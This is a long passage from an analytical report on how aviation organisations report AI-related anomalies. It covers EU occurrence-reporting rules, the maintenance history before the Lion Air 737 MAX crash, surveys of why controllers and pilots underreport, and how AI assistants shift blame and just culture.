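Defect reports and hazard reports contain different information because their readers need different things. A good defect entry is short and describes what the machine did, such as which warning appeared and in which phase of flight. It usually leaves out how busy the crew were, whether they believed the machine and how close they came to acting on its output. A mechanic can replace a pump without those details, but they are most of the evidence for a human–AI interaction hazard.

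Suppose the controller from the thunderstorm example calls technical support at the end of his shift. The entry reads "Assistant gave unsuitable heading, 16:40." An engineer confirms that the weather feed was live, the servers recorded no errors and the software was the approved version. She replays the data and gets the same heading, towards a gap the forecast showed between two storms. Every component has met its specification, so she does her job properly by closing the entry with "no fault found".

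Suppose the controller files a safety report instead. He writes that he was handling twelve aircraft, that the advice looked exactly like the good advice before it, and that he caught the problem only because a pilot had just asked about the weather. The analyst asks his colleagues and finds two who remember something similar. One of them passed the heading on to a pilot, who refused it. All three events happened while a line of storms was breaking up. The safety office can warn the other controllers that day, ask for a display that shows the age of the forecast, and send the supplier three cases to work on.

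If the controller uses only the technical route, the organisation loses the near-acceptance, the two earlier events and the warning. But the analyst can't retrain the model, and without an engineer's check she wouldn't know whether the weather feed had frozen. The organisation needs both the engineer and the analyst to work on the same event, but the controller has no obvious reason to fill in two forms.

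### How European law sorts occurrences

European law makes a similar division. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the occurrences that people must report. Its first four annexes cover the operation of aircraft; their technical condition, maintenance and repair; air navigation services; and aerodromes and ground services. A fifth covers simpler aircraft, gliders and balloons. The Commission divided the lists this way so that each group of staff could find the events it must report.

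The annex on operating aircraft already requires crews to report "Misinterpretation of automation mode or of any flight deck information" if it endangered anyone or could have done so. They must also report a loss of situational awareness, including awareness of modes and systems, and any event in which human performance contributed or could have contributed to an accident or serious incident. A pilot who misunderstood an AI cockpit assistant and nearly descended too early would therefore have to report the event, even if the assistant had worked perfectly.

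A separate part of the same annex lists technical occurrences, including a malfunction or defect of an indication system that misleads the crew. A broken display that misleads a pilot is therefore a technical occurrence, while a pilot's misreading of a working display belongs under air operations. European law requires people to report both, even when the cause looks technical. Under a remark in the annex, people must also report a listed event when it happens outside the category of activity it is listed under.

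The two entries still leave a gap, because an AI assistant with no defect may give poor advice that the crew understand correctly and reject. The annex on technical condition has a wider entry, for any "failure, malfunction, defect or other occurrence" that may make a product unsafe. "Other occurrence" could include an AI anomaly without a failure. However, the entry covers products with an aircraft design approval, such as a type certificate, so it would normally exclude software on a control-room computer.

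The lists changed in the summer of 2026, when the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1821 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of an amending regulation, replaced all five annexes and added a sixth for drones. Misread automation remains on the list for aircraft crews, and a matching entry covers remote crews in the more tightly regulated drone operations. The remote crews' entry on situational awareness also mentions inadequate interaction with the equipment that controls the drone. This entry comes closest to describing a hazard in the interaction between a person and a machine, but it still describes the problem as a loss of awareness by the crew.

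The amendment also added a duty to report abnormal system behaviour, but only for one kind of cause. The new entry reads "Abnormal behaviour of a system due to an information security incident" (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*). Examples include malware and compromised data. The entry took effect on 17 August 2026 and applies across flying, maintenance, air navigation and ground services. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the Commission's reasons in English on its page *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1821* (2026). The Commission wanted a broad, generic entry "without prescriptive detail" because accidental security incidents can also endanger safety.

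A controller whose assistant behaves strangely now has an entry that fits if the cause is malware, but not if the cause is training data that held few storms of that shape. The two cases might look identical on the screen, so the controller would have to know the cause to decide whether the entry applies, and usually only an investigation could establish it. The new entry does show that the Commission is willing to list odd system behaviour in general terms, without naming every part that might fail.

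### The same split in air traffic management

The air navigation annex separates events involving aircraft from problems with services. "Aircraft-related occurrences" include two aircraft flying too close together, an aircraft departing from its clearance and an aircraft entering a runway by mistake. "Degradation or total loss of services or functions" includes failures of communication, surveillance, navigation or data processing. Neither the 2015 list nor the 2026 list has a controller equivalent of the flight crew entry on misread automation.

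The thunderstorm recommendation is hard to place on this list because no aircraft flew the bad heading and no service stopped. The nearest entry covers missing, "significantly incorrect, corrupted, inadequate or misleading" information from a support service, such as a weather service or navigation database. A frozen weather feed fits it well. If the model mishandled good weather data, the entry fits only if someone counts the assistant as a support service and its advice as significantly misleading.

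The controller could also use the entry for events in which human performance contributed, or could have contributed, to an accident or serious incident. That entry would make more sense to a colleague who had followed the advice than to a controller who had spotted the problem and done his job well. He can still file a voluntary report, but the list does little to help him recognise the event as something to report.

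Air traffic organisations also need a way to report AI errors to the people who can correct them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work, using a framework from a 2025 research seminar on human oversight of AI. It applies the framework to air traffic control, hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the air traffic example, a controller can override or modify a recommendation, switch off a function, call technical support or log the problem for later. Supervisors look for similar errors across sectors (the blocks of airspace that controllers work) and pass incidents to design, management, safety and legal teams.

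System and safety engineers then look for root causes, "translating operational problems into technical specifications". Developers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected and may retrain the model. The organisation also logs and measures AI errors that cause no safety incident. In such an organisation, the engineers might have a record of the thunderstorm recommendation even if the controller never mentioned it.

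Researchers worked out this example from a template, not from a survey of what air traffic organisations do. Parts of it can only describe a possible future, since no system in operation yet automates controllers' decisions. It still helps show where information might be lost. A log can show that the controller rejected a heading, but not that he nearly accepted it. An engineer might turn "I almost read this out because I was busy" into "reduce recommendations near breaking storm lines". That is a sensible specification, but it omits the controller's workload, which a supervisor could have reduced by splitting the sector between two controllers.

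Gaube and colleagues' framework does allow the people overseeing an AI system to change the task, the staff's training or the organisation as well as the model. It lists unsuitable interfaces, alert fatigue and gaps in controllers' experience among the risks to assess. An air traffic organisation would still have to make sure that errors sent to the design team also reach the people with authority over training and staffing.

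### Why an AI anomaly fits badly

Maintenance works best when a failed part leaves evidence that a test can find, but an AI anomaly may involve no failed part. Some wrong forecasts are normal for a probabilistic model, so an engineer who receives a defect entry about one of them has nothing to repair. The error becomes important if it happens more often than expected, or always in the same dangerous situation, and engineers won't see that pattern if they close each entry separately.

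The anomaly may also not recur, either because it depended on an unusual combination of traffic and weather or because the supplier has since updated the model. Engineers can often reproduce the output of a model that doesn't change during use if the organisation has kept the exact inputs and software version. Gaube and colleagues want systems to log intermediate steps, such as wind estimates and waypoint calculations, so that experts can trace why a prediction went wrong. But a replay doesn't recreate the conditions the controller was working in, so it can't show why a competent person nearly used the heading the assistant chose.

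A "no fault found" result is easy to misread because it can mean either that the system is healthy or that the test didn't cover the problem. For a pump with well-understood faults, it is often reasonable to assume the system is healthy. That assumption is much less safe for a learned model, because testing servers and data links reveals little about the quality of the model's advice.

Users may themselves report anomalies as technical faults, since pilots often blame a system malfunction when automation surprises them. A pilot who thinks something is broken will naturally write a defect entry. The engineer looks for a malfunction, finds none and closes the entry. The pilot believes the problem is being dealt with, while the engineer believes there was no problem, so neither tells the safety analyst.

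A single anomaly can also be evidence of more than one hazard. Ziakkas and colleagues list "algorithmic drift", a gradual loss of accuracy, and suggest continuously validating the model. They list over-reliance on AI advice separately, and for that they suggest training and better operating procedures. If a controller accepts a bad heading from an AI assistant that used to be reliable, both hazards may be involved. Engineers could restore the model's accuracy without addressing the over-reliance, and the controller might then accept bad advice again the next time the model drifts.

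### What happened before the Lion Air accident

An accident that didn't involve AI shows how much a defect entry can leave out. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A conventional automated system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high.

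KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, follows the aircraft through the maintenance stops before the accident.

| Stop (UTC date) | What crews had reported | What engineers did | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manado, 26 October | Warning flags in place of speed and altitude on the captain's display | Ran a self-test on a stall-management computer and erased the fault message | Passed |
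| Denpasar, 27 October | The same flags | Ran the self-test again and erased the message | Passed |
| Manado, 27 October | The flags, plus two trim warning lights | Self-test failed; reset circuit breakers and reconnected plugs | Passed |
| Denpasar, 28 October | The flags and lights, plus the autothrottle disconnecting during take-off | Self-test failed; reset circuit breakers, then replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor | No current faults |
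| Jakarta, 28 October | Speed and altitude disagreements, and a warning light for the control-feel system | Flushed air-data modules and cleaned a connector | Passed |

All five stops ended with a satisfactory test. At two of them, the self-test failed at first and passed after engineers reset the circuit breakers. At Manado, rain and the risk of lightning kept the engineer from checking the wiring. The next morning, the crew told him the problem had appeared several times and asked for more work on it. He suggested that Denpasar might be a better place to do it.

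The engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor because the problem kept coming back. Tests after the accident showed that the old sensor had a broken circuit that worked above about 60°C and failed below it. The replacement was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not detect it. The engineer used an approved alternative test because Denpasar lacked the recommended equipment, but did not record the readings.

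The next crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta that evening. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, was active throughout the flight. The captain's and first officer's displays showed different speeds and altitudes, and MCAS kept trimming the nose down until the crew switched off the electric stabiliser trim. They continued to Jakarta and landed safely.

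The crew entered the speed and altitude disagreements and the control-feel warning light in the technical log. They did not mention the stick shaker or that they had cut out the trim. They also couldn't report an angle-of-attack disagreement, because that alert was not available on the aircraft. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have fixed the problem. The Jakarta engineers followed the procedures for the symptoms in the log, the tests passed, and they released the aircraft at 02:30.

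According to the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report of November 2018, the captain did file a safety report through the airline's electronic system, and it described the trim running in the wrong direction, which the log entry had left out. The aircraft still took off with its next crew at about 06:20, less than seven and a half hours after it had arrived. Even a good safety office might not read a report that quickly overnight, so a safety report can't replace a complete log entry when the aircraft is due to leave in the morning.

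FlightGlobal reported from the investigation that the crew of the accident flight did not know about the earlier control problems. The previous crew, flying from Denpasar, had known about the sensor replacement, and the investigators thought this "may have helped" them. On the accident flight, the first officer worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed while MCAS activated repeatedly. The pilots did not identify the stabiliser problem, which the previous crew had stopped with the cut-out switches.

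The accident is limited evidence about AI because a physical sensor was faulty and KNKT also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. The crew may have left things out of the log because they were tired, or because they listed the messages they saw on the displays, so the omissions don't show that they considered the stick shaker somebody else's concern. The flight manual and training did not mention MCAS, so the crew had no name for what had moved the trim. AI users may have the same difficulty when a system does something nobody has described to them.

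Under European classifications, the Denpasar flight would have been both an operational and a technical occurrence, because stick shaker activation is listed as an air operations event and misleading indications from a faulty system are technical occurrences. Both the engineers and the next crew needed to know about the stick shaker and the cut-out switches, the engineers to understand the defect and the crew to understand the danger.

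Years earlier, Boeing had also assessed a fault separately from the situation pilots would face. In simulator tests of an unwanted MCAS activation, its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and observed the pilots' response. They did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots never had to deal with the stick shaker and the disagreeing displays at the same time. Boeing rated the hazard "major" and kept that rating in 2016, after raising the system's maximum stabiliser movement from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 at low speeds. Developers could make the same mistake with an AI assistant if they tested how a controller handles a bad recommendation on its own, but not during a thunderstorm with twelve aircraft on frequency.

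### When engineers should come first

Some AI anomalies are technical faults. If the weather feed has frozen, a technician may be able to restart it within minutes, while a safety analyst who reads about it a week later can do less to help. The Lion Air case also partly supports sending anomalies to engineers. An engineer noticed that the problem kept returning and suspected the right component, and a laboratory examination then found the broken circuit, which a safety analyst could not have found from crew reports.

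Sending every anomaly to the safety office would also create a lot of work. A tool that makes 1,000 predictions a day with 95 per cent accuracy is wrong about 50 times a day. If users wrote a safety report on each error, the few important reports would be hard to find. It makes sense for engineers to count routine errors automatically and for people to report the ones that surprise them, almost mislead them or seem to form a pattern.

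But the engineering route is not always faster. Restarting a data feed is quick, but Gaube and colleagues note that changes to air traffic systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers can use them. If the supplier has to retrain the model first, the wait may be longer. Meanwhile, controllers keep using the old version, and a warning from the safety office may be their only protection.

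Deciding where to report an anomaly is the hardest part, because the controller who sees it usually can't tell a frozen data feed from a weakness in the model. An investigation may reasonably conclude that the fault was technical, but a controller's assumption that it is technical is a poor reason not to file a safety report. New report categories may help, but an organisation could also let controllers write one report that goes to both the engineers and the safety office. Safety analysts would have to read some reports about frozen feeds, but controllers would no longer have to diagnose the AI assistant at the end of a shift.

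## Why do people who noticed something not report it?

Even if a single form goes to both the engineers and the safety office, the controller who rejected the heading towards the thunderstorms still has to fill it in after a shift in which nothing bad happened. In *Trusting the Process*, Pierobon (2026) asks aviation specialists why people in this position report or stay silent. One of them, the human-factors consultant Antonio Cortés, says employees ask themselves, sometimes unconsciously, whether a report is "worth the effort, the exposure, and the emotional energy".

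Whether people report something they noticed depends on how much effort the report takes, whether the event seems to qualify, what colleagues will think, whether anyone will respond, and what harm could come to others if they say nothing or to themselves if they report. The studies in this section cover ordinary hazards such as fatigue, equipment problems and near misses, so applying their findings to AI anomalies is an inference.

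### What people weigh up

In *Silence in the Tower*, Under and Gerede (2021) asked 212 Turkish air traffic controllers to rate 25 reasons for not filing a voluntary report, from 1 (absolutely disagree) to 5 (absolutely agree), with 3 for unsure. About 26 per cent had come across something worth reporting and stayed silent. Excluding the 18 per cent who had never come across anything to report, the share was almost a third. The study used convenience and snowball sampling, so these shares may not hold for all Turkish controllers.

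| Type of reason | Average rating | Reason with the highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Futility | 2.81 | Earlier reports have been covered up (3.13) |
| Fear | 2.79 | I will face the same problems as colleagues who reported (3.08) |
| Relationships | 2.45 | I do not want to stir up trouble with co-workers (2.89) |
| Disengagement | 2.20 | Reporting will not do me any good (2.90) |

All four averages are below 3, so controllers on the whole leaned towards disagreeing. Those who had stayed silent agreed more than those who had reported (2.91 versus 2.34). This is consistent with these reasons keeping people from reporting, although some controllers may have come up with their reasons after staying silent.

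Effort seems to be a fairly small obstacle. Lack of time averaged 2.23 and not knowing how to report averaged 2.07. This is an inference, but an AI anomaly could take more effort to report because a useful account needs details that are no longer on the screen by the end of the shift, such as the exact advice and the traffic at the time. A system that saved those details automatically would reduce the effort.

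Doubt about whether an event is reportable is harder to measure. None of the 25 reasons in Under and Gerede's questionnaire is that the event seemed too minor or might not count. They study silence as the deliberate withholding of information, so the questionnaire would miss a controller who never thought of the event as reportable. The nearest statement, that reporting is not the respondent's job, had the lowest rating, at 1.90. But an EASA representative told Pierobon that people hesitate because they are unsure what is reportable, and said that incomplete and ambiguous reports are welcome. John Goglia, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, described staff who put up with a faulty procedure for a while because they want to be sure they are right before they put anything in writing.

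AI probably increases this doubt more than it affects the other considerations, though this too is inference. A mechanic who finds a crack knows it is a crack, but a controller who finds a heading absurd may wonder whether the assistant used information he didn't have. Staff can also learn from past reports what a reporting system is for. After a fatal air tanker crash in Australia, investigators found that the operator's incident reports had mainly concerned maintenance, according to The Canberra Times' *Air tanker crew received incomplete safety information before fatal crash*. This made the company less likely to consider operational risks. Conversely, staff who think safety reports are only about flying might not report AI anomalies.

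Turkish controllers gave a fairly high rating (2.87) to not wanting to expose co-workers' faults as a reason for not reporting, and Cortés mentions dispatchers who fear a reputation for slowing the operation down. A report about software should be easier to write because it need not expose a colleague. It becomes harder if a colleague followed the same advice an hour earlier, or if the supervisor campaigned for the assistant.

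People may also expect less of a response to a report about AI, because retraining can take a long time and a model's output can be hard to explain. Cortés warns that employees who treat a reporting system like a help desk expect an immediate fix and a confirmation email. Users of an AI tool may be especially likely to treat it this way because they take their other software problems to a real help desk. But a newly installed tool may have a project team that is eager for comments.

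Finally, the controller may underestimate the harm to others because he sees only his own screen. If the same model runs at forty desks, the advice he easily rejected could reach thirty-nine other people, some of them tired or new. One colleague's ordinary slip doesn't spread this way. The controller may also fear harm to himself. Fear rated almost as high as futility in the Turkish survey, and AI could change who gets the blame.

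### Norman's study of four professions

Most research on reporting concerns pilots. In *Whether Report?*, James Norman, an airline pilot who teaches safety management for a pilots' union, compares them with air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and dispatchers. Dispatchers plan and monitor flights from the ground and share operational control with the captain. Norman's survey was open to anyone working in US commercial aviation and drew about 400 responses. It covered the organisation's safety values, obstacles to reporting, previous experience of reporting, reporting culture and just culture. He then held confidential interviews of about an hour each and analysed the transcripts by hand and with language-processing software.

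Pilots and dispatchers had a better experience of reporting than controllers and maintenance staff. A pilot who reports a mistake may get a debriefing or extra simulator time, and the corrective action is often aimed at the organisation or the regulator rather than the pilot. Almost all controllers and maintenance staff agreed that their programmes offered little help of this kind. When a report did lead to action, the action was often punitive or seemed so to them. Mid-career staff viewed just culture more favourably than younger or older colleagues.

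Norman found a persistent blame culture in maintenance and suggested several causes. As many as 30 technicians may work on an aircraft during a major overhaul, but one person signs the release. By one estimate, airlines also outsource more than half of US maintenance, so technicians may worry that reporting poor work will lead an airline to take its business elsewhere.

Norman also estimates how much each group underreports. US airlines' own reporting figures are protected, so he used reports to ASRS, the national system that NASA runs, and adjusted them for the size of each group. Pilots are the only group without an estimate, which implies that he used their reporting rate as the baseline. If so, "50 per cent underreporting" means that the average controller files half as many reports as the average pilot, not that controllers report only half the hazards they notice.

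| Group | ASRS reports per month, 2022 | Norman's estimate of underreporting | Estimate if the pilots' rate were half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 4,732 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Air traffic controllers | 384 | About 50% | None |
| Maintenance staff | 207 | About 96% | About 92% |
| Dispatchers | 160 | About 32% | None; about 36% more reports than pilots |

The last column is a calculation to show how much depends on the baseline, and the pilots' rate may be too high. *Whether Report* (Norman, 2021), a set of slides for an industry meeting, points out that ASRS serves all of general and commercial aviation, so private pilots can add to the pilots' total. Norman doesn't publish the group sizes he used, but the slides put the number of US dispatchers at 2,745 in 2019. If he used that figure, his 32 per cent implies a pilot group of about 55,000. The United States has several hundred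 thousand licensed pilots, so he may have divided reports from all kinds of pilots by the number who fly for airlines. That would inflate the pilots' rate and make every other group look worse by comparison.

The groups also encounter different hazards. A pilot may meet weather, traffic and an unfamiliar airport in one day, while a technician may spend the day on one landing gear. Nobody knows how many reportable hazards each group notices, and pilots don't report all of theirs either. Controllers and technicians may also record problems through channels that don't feed into ASRS. The estimates for controllers and dispatchers are therefore too uncertain to measure how much they leave unreported. The gap for maintenance is so large that it remains even if the baseline is halved, although different work and separate defect records could explain part of it.

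This matters for AI because controllers and technicians, Norman's two less trusting groups, may be among the first to see certain anomalies. Controllers receive an AI assistant's advice directly, and technicians see what AI maintenance tools recommend.

### What happens when nobody answers

All four groups in Norman's study complained that they heard nothing after reporting. Some interviewees had memorised the automated email that acknowledged each report. Norman calls this the "black hole effect" and found that it strongly discouraged people from reporting again. Cortés uses the same image for reports that disappear.

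One controller told Norman that he replays an event's recordings himself before he files a report, because he doesn't trust the review committee to send him its findings. Pilots and dispatchers have begun to do something similar with public tracking data, which let them check how far apart two aircraft were. These checks would be less useful for an AI anomaly, because replaying the radar picture can show a controller where the storms were but wouldn't show why the assistant chose the heading.

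Norman reports that a good just culture largely removes the frustration caused by missing feedback. This is plausible, since people who trust their employer may assume that a silent safety office is still working on the problem. However, the abstract of the dissertation behind the article, *A Cross-Sectional Exploratory Study On Voluntary Reporting Of Professional Groups* (Norman, 2022), describes only "limited mediation of just culture". Mediation would also mean that missing feedback lowers people's opinion of the just culture and that this lower opinion makes them report less, which is different from a just culture softening the effect of missing feedback. To show softening, a researcher would have to compare how much silence discourages people in fair and unfair organisations. The article's claim is therefore better treated as a reasonable hypothesis than as an established effect.

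If it is right, it would be useful for AI, where a full answer may take months. Goglia gives the example of one major airline that requires first-line managers to give some answer by the end of the shift, even if only that they have passed the concern to the safety committee.

### Differences between employers

People with the same job may report differently depending on who employs them. EASA's *Article 89 Report*, published in June 2026, examines how employment and working conditions relate to safety among pilots, cabin crew and staff in airline operations centres. Consultants combined surveys of these workers with occurrence reports from the European Central Repository and found no statistically robust or systemic causal link between those conditions and safety outcomes. Staff at different types of airline described their conditions differently, but EASA (2026) says in its announcement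 that these perceptions did not necessarily show up in the occurrence data.

According to Aviation Today's *EASA Report Exposes Safety Reporting Divide And Rising Aircrew Fatigue Concerns*, traditional network airlines recorded more fatigue reports than low-cost airlines and some wet-lease operators, which supply other airlines with aircraft and crews. The survey answers suggest that the difference may reflect how safe people feel reporting rather than how tired they are. Some staff with less secure contracts worried about their careers, their contracts and how the company would react. A 2016 survey of 7,239 European pilots, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, had already found more negative views of safety culture at low-cost and cargo airlines than at network airlines, although most pilots thought their own company's culture was strong.

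Using occurrence reports to check whether these attitudes matter is circular, because the attitudes affect what gets reported. If crews at one airline are afraid to report fatigue, the repository will contain fewer fatigue reports from that airline, and the fear will appear harmless. The European Transport Workers' Federation argues in *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns* (2026) that few reports may mean underreporting where the reporting culture is weak. The federation represents workers and has an interest in the answer, but its logic holds. The data are more informative about accidents and serious incidents, which are difficult to hide. EASA acknowledges limits in the data and plans to strengthen reporting culture.

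The same problem would arise with an AI tool used at several airlines. Suppose crews at one airline file thirty reports about odd advice and crews at another file two. The second airline may have a better-configured tool, or its crews may be on short contracts and prefer not to complain about the airline's software.

Australian Flying's *Reporting culture concerns in aerial firefighting pilot survey* (2026) describes an Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) survey of 149 aerial firefighting pilots. In the period the survey covered, 61 per cent had experienced an incident and 35 per cent had reported one to an outside agency. At least 43 per cent of the pilots who experienced an incident therefore reported none, and some of the others may have reported only one of several incidents.

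The pilots' sharpest criticism was that the agencies directing their flights did not respond adequately to reports. This doesn't prove that poor responses caused the gap, because pilots may have judged some incidents too minor to report. But ATSB's *Analysis of Australian aerial firefighting agency and operator interviews regarding aviation safety* notes that aircraft operators had already made similar criticisms of the agencies' reporting and feedback processes to a Royal Commission after the 2019–20 fire season. In the interviews, agency representatives and aircraft operators held opposing views of safety culture. An agency that asked only its own managers whether the reporting system worked might therefore get a reassuring answer that the pilots would dispute.

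### How an oddity becomes normal

When the same harmless oddity keeps returning, people may stop seeing it as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the decisions before the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

The first time an AI assistant suggests a strange heading, the controller is surprised, checks the weather and rejects it. The next time, he remembers that nothing happened and checks more quickly. After a month he handles it by routine and might describe it to a trainee as "just something it does". Each harmless outcome seems to confirm that the oddity is safe, although it may only show that he caught it or that conditions were good.

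In an example involving older technology, several crews in Maine found a localizer, the radio beam that guides aircraft to the centreline of a runway, as much as 200 feet off to the right. The weather was good enough for them to see and correct the error. Global Aerospace, an aviation insurer, presumes in *Safety Reporting*, an article on its safety site, that they therefore did not consider it particularly significant, but it does not quote the crews as saying so. Leaving such an error unreported is dangerous because a crew descending through cloud or snow would depend on the beam and could not correct the error by eye until very late.

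The Dutch pilot survey found that most surprises with conventional automation also end well. Pilots therefore get used to treating surprises as harmless.

Habituation is a particular problem for reporting AI anomalies, because what counts as an anomaly depends on what the user expects. Once controllers see the strange heading as normal for the assistant, they may no longer think there is anything to report. The heading is still a hazard for a trainee, a visiting colleague or anyone too busy to apply the usual correction. Waiting to be sure, as Goglia observed some people do, makes this worse, because by the time a controller has seen the heading often enough to be certain it is a pattern, he may also be used to it.

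Knowing a tool's weaknesses can help its users, as it does the UK controllers, but it doesn't help the supplier, the safety office or users elsewhere if nobody tells them. A software update might interrupt the habituation by replacing familiar oddities with new ones, so the weeks after an update may be a good time to ask users what has surprised them. This is a guess, but an organisation could easily test it.

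### Protection or a visible response?

Pierobon's interviewees disagree about what matters most. Cortés thinks that believing a report will lead to meaningful action often outweighs everything else. Goglia goes further, saying that confidentiality is often less critical than organisations assume, since colleagues can usually work out who wrote a report from its details. Jurgita Baleviciene, head of safety at the airline Avion Express, puts trust first, including trust that admitting a mistake will not lead to punishment. The EASA representative also emphasises trust and perceived consequences. All four speak from experience, but three of them advise, manage or regulate reporting systems, and none gives data to settle the disagreement.

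The surveys also leave it unclear whether futility or fear is the bigger reason. The Turkish controllers rated the two almost equally, only 0.02 points apart. The Australian firefighting pilots were most critical of the response to reports. But *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, a survey of 270 Australian-based pilots, found that 54 per cent lacked confidence in their organisation's just culture, and that fear of reprisal from the employer was the main reason for underreporting. Norman's controllers, however, reported more than their low opinion of just culture would suggest.

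Some of this disagreement may come from the kind of report people have in mind. To report fatigue, a pilot has to say "I was unfit to fly". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, ran an online survey in August and September 2026 that drew about 7,200 responses. EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) reports that 24.2 per cent usually flew without reporting fatigue when it made them unfit for duty, and only 11.9 per cent trusted their airline's fatigue reporting system. Fernandez's *El 47% de los pilotos europeos teme notificar que a veces vuela* (2026) reports that 47 per cent feared reporting that they sometimes fly fatigued. Participants were self-selected, so exhausted or angry pilots may be overrepresented. Still, pilots reporting their own fatigue have an obvious reason to worry about protection, while someone reporting a misaligned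 radio beam has less to fear and more reason to ask whether anyone will fix it.

Goglia's point about confidentiality makes fair treatment more important, because secrecy offers little protection if colleagues can identify the reporter anyway. An organisation that knows who wrote a report can still refuse to punish them, and it can reply to them, which it can't do if the report is anonymous. Confidential programmes try to protect reporters' identities while still being able to reply to them. CHIRP's *Air Transport Edition ATFB 157* (2026) explains that the British programme deletes reporters' personal details once it has completed a report. It can write back until then, but it would presumably have to publish any later news for everyone and hope that the reporter reads it.

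For AI anomalies, whether the prospect of a useful response or trust that the report won't be used against the reporter matters more probably depends on how much he reveals about himself. A controller who writes "The assistant suggested a heading into a storm" admits no mistake of his own, so the prospect of a useful response may be enough to get him to report it. If he adds "I almost read it out because I was busy", he also has to trust that nobody will use it against him. An organisation that responds quickly but punishes mistakes might receive many reports of bad advice and never learn how close its controllers came to following it.

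## How does working with an AI system change the fear of blame?

Suppose the busy controller hadn't caught himself and had read out the assistant's heading, and turbulence in the storm had injured several passengers. Investigators would ask why he sent the aircraft there when his own display showed the storm. Suppose that on another day the assistant recommends a turn away from turbulence he can't see. The advice looks just as odd, so he leaves the aircraft on course, and the turbulence injures several passengers. This time investigators would ask why he ignored a system his employer had installed to prevent such injuries.

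People who work with an AI assistant may fear blame for ignoring advice that turns out to be right, or for following advice that turns out to be wrong. Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol, the organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, calls this a double bind in *The Future Impact of Digital Assistants on Aviation Safety Culture* (2023). In the example, the two recommendations looked equally odd when the controller had to decide, and only the outcome showed which one he should have trusted.

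Aviation has dealt with a similar dilemma by making a rule. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. International rules now require pilots to follow that system unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so a pilot who complies has a defence whatever happens next. But such a rule suits only a system that is right almost every time in one narrow situation. If an assistant is wrong one time in twenty, the controller still has to make the decision and may be blamed for the outcome.

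### Why the blame may fall on the person

Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, expects certification to expose users to blame, because once a regulator has approved an AI system as fit for purpose, people may assume that any accident was the user's fault. The manufacturer can also argue that the human remained in charge. Kirwan calls this argument disingenuous when the system heavily influences its user, because people come to rely on a useful tool and may lose some of their skill and situational awareness.

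He also expects developers to be tempted to classify their products at the lower levels, because more autonomous systems will probably need more work to certify. That could affect blame too, since a lower level implies that the user had more control.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from older disasters, applies her idea to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so on Elish's account the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. The autopilot was conventional automation, not AI. Because the pilots did make serious errors after ice blocked the speed sensors, the case is better evidence of how certification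 can direct suspicion than of unfair blame.

Opinion can also change as more evidence comes in. Kirwan recalls that after the first 737 MAX accident, several pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. People accepted that the design had to change only after the second accident.

A controller could also be blamed for not using an optional tool. In an early trial of an assistant for tower controllers, the participants thought it would be most useful when they were very busy, which suggests switching it on only when needed. If an accident happened while it was off, people would ask whether its advice could have prevented the accident.

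### How fear could change a report

Kirwan worries that people will report less openly how they made their decisions. A controller might write that he thought the AI could be right but preferred to rely on his own experience. This would be very useful to a safety analyst but could cause the controller problems in court. Admitting that he had doubted the AI's advice but followed it anyway would be just as awkward.

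A controller who fears blame can protect himself by leaving his reasoning out of his report. If he ignored good advice, he might write that he hadn't noticed it. The safety office might then ask for a more prominent display, although the real problem was that he saw the advice and didn't believe it. If he followed bad advice despite his doubts, he might write only that the assistant had recommended the heading. The supplier would learn of the bad advice, but nobody would learn that the controller had doubted it and had no quick way to check.

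Fear could also change what people do during the operation. Kirwan suggests they may avoid using the AI, or always agree with it when a situation isn't clear-cut. An organisation that tracks override rates would see fewer overrides and might conclude that staff trusted the system more.

Kirwan gives no examples of reports distorted by fear, so this remains an argument about what people are likely to do. There is some evidence that aviation staff worry about accountability. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) presents a 2024/2025 EASA survey that asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Two thirds rejected at least one. Some of their reasons concerned effects on users, including accountability, data protection and threats to their profession. Others concerned the systems themselves, including their performance and the respondents' mistrust of AI.

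The professionals strongly favoured regulation in all eight cases. For the case that involved working in a team with an AI system, the survey also covered responsibility and accountability. But the survey measured comfort, trust and acceptance, so we can't tell from it whether people who worry about accountability would write less frank reports. Someone could reject an AI system because accountability is unclear and still report its errors openly, perhaps hoping their employer would remove it.

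### Applying the just culture definition

Just culture is supposed to reduce this fear. European law defines it as protecting "front-line operators or other persons" from punishment for some acts but not others. The table applies the definition's main phrases to the two accidents in the opening example.

| Phrase in the definition | He ignored good advice | He followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| "actions, omissions or decisions" | Covers his decision to stay on course | Covers passing on the heading and failing to check it |
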